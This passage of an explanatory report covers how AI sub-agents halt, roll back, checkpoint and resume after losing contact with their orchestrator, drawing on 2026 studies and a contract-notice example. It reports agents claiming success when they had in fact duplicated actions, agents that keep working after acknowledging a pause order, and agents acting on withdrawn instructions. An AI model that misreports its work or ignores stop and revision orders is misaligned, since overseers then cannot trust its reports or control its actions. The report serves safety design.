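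In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two runs out of three. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole saga in advance, succeeded in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, all three failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and newer models may do better, but even cancelling two bookings was unreliable.

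An agent can also reverse more than it needs to. In another test, with no spending limit, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so the original version might have behaved differently.

RAC's default would be dangerous for the notices. If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects, so it could leave a sent notice uncorrected. It would be safer to treat an action with no compensation as permanent and alert a person.

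### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state that an agent can return to. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and found that they save different things. LangGraph saves the conversation and the progress of the task. Cline also saves the project's files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its running programs. None of these restores a payment system or a customer's mailbox.

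Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring nothing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that restores an agent's conversation and files to the same earlier point and adds a summary of what went wrong. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks.

| What the agent could do after an error | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from where it was | 62.2% |
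| Restore conversation and files, with a summary | 87.8% |
| Restore files only, with a summary | 65.9% |
| Restore conversation and files, without a summary | 51.2% |
| Restore conversation only, with a summary | 43.9% |

In the last row, the agent returned to an earlier conversation, but its later changes remained in the files. A sub-agent is in a similar position if it resumes from an old conversation and finds a database it has already half edited.

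Even a complete copy isn't always safe to restore. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The state must be fully recorded, the agent must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The database edits can meet all three conditions for a while, but a notice fails the third as soon as it is delivered.

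Restoring can also destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, putting back the whole saved file erased edits someone else had made later. Merging the versions preserved edits in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. So before restoring an account's old terms, the company should check that nobody has changed the account since.

### The action under way when contact fails

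The notice without a reply is a different problem, because neither repeating it nor skipping it is safe.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a notice period to 60 days is idempotent, but adding 30 days to it isn't. A sender can make an email request safe to repeat by including an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on each retry. If the mailing service supports these keys, it ignores a second request with the same one.

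*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the moment of failure matters by interrupting actions before any change, partway through the change, or after the change but before the reply reached the agent. The table covers four tasks with two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and counts only cases where the agent could complete the task when no fault occurred.

| Response to the fault | Recovered: before the change | Recovered: partway | Recovered: after, reply lost |
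|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Stopping partway was by far the worst. The agent recovered in only one task, where it could see that the cloud service it had been setting up already existed. In another task, the interrupted command left a lock file behind, and the retries failed because nothing removed it.

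Keys made little difference because the services in these four tasks didn't support them. When Sah and colleagues added support across all 12 tasks in their main set, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%.

Checking whether an action went through before retrying it can fail if the original request is still on its way. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nearly 26,000 tests with simulated services for email, billing and other work. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was late, typically because they checked, found nothing and sent it again. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent these duplicates unless the delay has a known limit.

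With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of cases. Automatically attached keys did so in 94%, without the long wait. Agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action, so the company should rely on the mailing service's records rather than the sub-agent's summary.

### Halt at once, finish the step or reverse?

A sub-agent that has lost contact could halt immediately, finish its current step first, or reverse what it has done.

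| Sub-agent's task | Halt at once | Finish the step, then halt | Reverse the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents | Safe | Safe, with little benefit | Nothing to reverse |
| Editing the database | Safe if each account is one transaction | Usually best | Possible if nobody has used or changed the account since |
| Sending notices | May leave one notice in doubt | Usually best | Impossible, though the company can send a correction |
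| Assigning callers to nurses | Leaves callers waiting | Best, if later calls go to a staffed desk | Would cancel help that callers still need |

Finishing the current step is a safe way to stop only if the step is short. A step should be one account in the database, or one letter when sending notices. Uploading 5,000 letters may be a single request, but finishing it would defeat the purpose of stopping. The step also has to end before the sub-agent's lease expires, or the database will reject it. If even one more action could do serious harm, such as a large payment to the wrong account, the sub-agent should halt at once and leave someone to sort out a step that may be half done.

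Reversing its edits is usually a poor default for a sub-agent that has lost contact. The orchestrator may only be slow, and its orders may still be right. Undoing 600 correct edits would then waste the work and require 600 more changes, each of which could also fail partway. The database may also reject those changes, because a check that blocks an old editor's writes will block its undo attempts too.

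The sub-agent should therefore normally wait for a new orchestrator or a person to decide whether to reverse its actions. *POLAR* describes a system called STRATUS that leaves reversal to a separate "undo agent", which keeps a list of the actions taken. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs. For the customer database, that would probably be the company or its software provider.

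### When many sub-agents halt together

A network fault can cut off every sub-agent at once. If 300 of them halt and each leaves one action in doubt, a person will need ten hours to check them all at two minutes each. If the sub-agents that assign callers also halt, callers get no help in the meantime.

The order they stop in also matters. If the database editor stops a minute before the notice sender, some customers may receive letters about terms that aren't yet on their accounts. The company could prevent this by having the notice sender write only to customers whose accounts the database marks as finished. The notices would then run out soon after the edits stopped, without the two sub-agents having to exchange messages.

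Sub-agents that restart together can cause a second failure. If 300 sub-agents reconnect within a second and each reads 50 records, the database gets 15,000 requests almost at once. Spreading the restarts over five minutes would reduce that to an average of 50 a second.

Little research covers reversing the work of several agents together. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and almost all the designs with transactions were for single agents. Reversing one agent's work can also damage another's. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that undoing a change in Cursor also reverted unrelated agents.

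### Making the halt last

The stop on M02712 failed after 60 minutes because the devices holding the brakes shut down. A software halt can fail similarly. If the "paused" setting exists only in a program's memory, a restart erases it. A work queue may also reassign an unfinished task to another agent when a timer runs out, and that agent will resume sending the old notices.

Permission to act should expire by itself, but an order to stop should stay in force until a named employee or a confirmed orchestrator clears it. The company can store the order in a lasting record, separate from the sub-agent, and have the queue, the database and any restarted agent check that record before doing anything. A timer can remind people that the job is waiting, as long as it can't restart the job.

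OpenClaw already uses a record of this sort to enforce its limit on repeated recoveries. It saves a "tombstone" on the session, which blocks automatic resumption after later restarts too. A company that wants a sub-agent to stay stopped after losing its orchestrator once would need to set the tombstone at that first loss.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety tests for agents, has a useful standard for a pause. The agent must stop changing things, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the order to pause but keeps working fails the test.

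However, a long halt shouldn't leave accounts locked. The sub-agent should finish or cancel its current transaction before halting. The database can then mark the account for review, so that staff can still help the customer.

### Resuming from an old transcript

An agent that resumes automatically from a saved transcript, as in OpenClaw, can end up following an outdated instruction, because restoring the agent doesn't correct its instructions.

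*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, nearly all involving several agents. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A language model made these judgments from records, and nobody reran the tasks, so the numbers are rough. They are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that retrying doesn't remove false information from an agent's context.

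A resumed agent may also repeat an action under a new identifier. Zheng and colleagues had an agent make a simulated bank transfer, then restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent paid again in all ten trials, while ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The bank could detect repeated reference numbers, but the model wrote a new one each time.

The software around the model should therefore create the idempotency key. It could combine the customer's number with the version of the terms, so a restarted sub-agent would get the same key for the same notice. A corrected notice would have a new version number and could still go out.

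### Rejoining after lost contact

When an orchestrator makes contact again, the sub-agent should stay halted until the two have established what happened. A suitable procedure would be:

1. The sub-agent's software confirms the orchestrator's identity and checks its number, to exclude one that has been replaced.
2. The orchestrator compares the accounts and the mailing records with the last known state. It sorts each item into finished, not started, changed by someone else or uncertain. Late requests may still arrive, so an uncertain notice stays uncertain until the mailing service confirms what happened to it.
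3. It withdraws the old orders, including queued messages, uploaded batches and tasks given to helpers.
4. It issues a complete new order, with the approved terms and a list of the remaining customers, and then clears the halt.

The third step needs enforcement outside the model. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Nvidia that gives each revision of a job its own version. When a new version replaces an old one, the old one loses permission to publish anything, even output it has already produced. The new version can still reuse valid work.

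A new order should replace the old one entirely instead of being added as a correction at the end of a long transcript. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models as web-browsing agents whose users revised or withdrew requests midway. The agents often kept relying on outdated assumptions even after receiving the change. It would also be wise to start with a single account and inspect the result, as a train crew tests the brakes after a lasting radio loss.

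Suppose the lawyer in the contract example has now approved corrected terms. The mailing service's records show 401 notices sent, so the one in doubt did go out. An employee has since manually changed two of the 600 accounts that the sub-agent edited.

The orchestrator can now order corrected terms for 998 accounts and ask an employee to look at the other two. The 401 customers who received the wrong notice get a correction, and the other 599 get one accurate letter. Resuming the old job would have sent 599 more wrong notices. Reversing all the edits first would have added 600 changes and erased the employee's work on two accounts.
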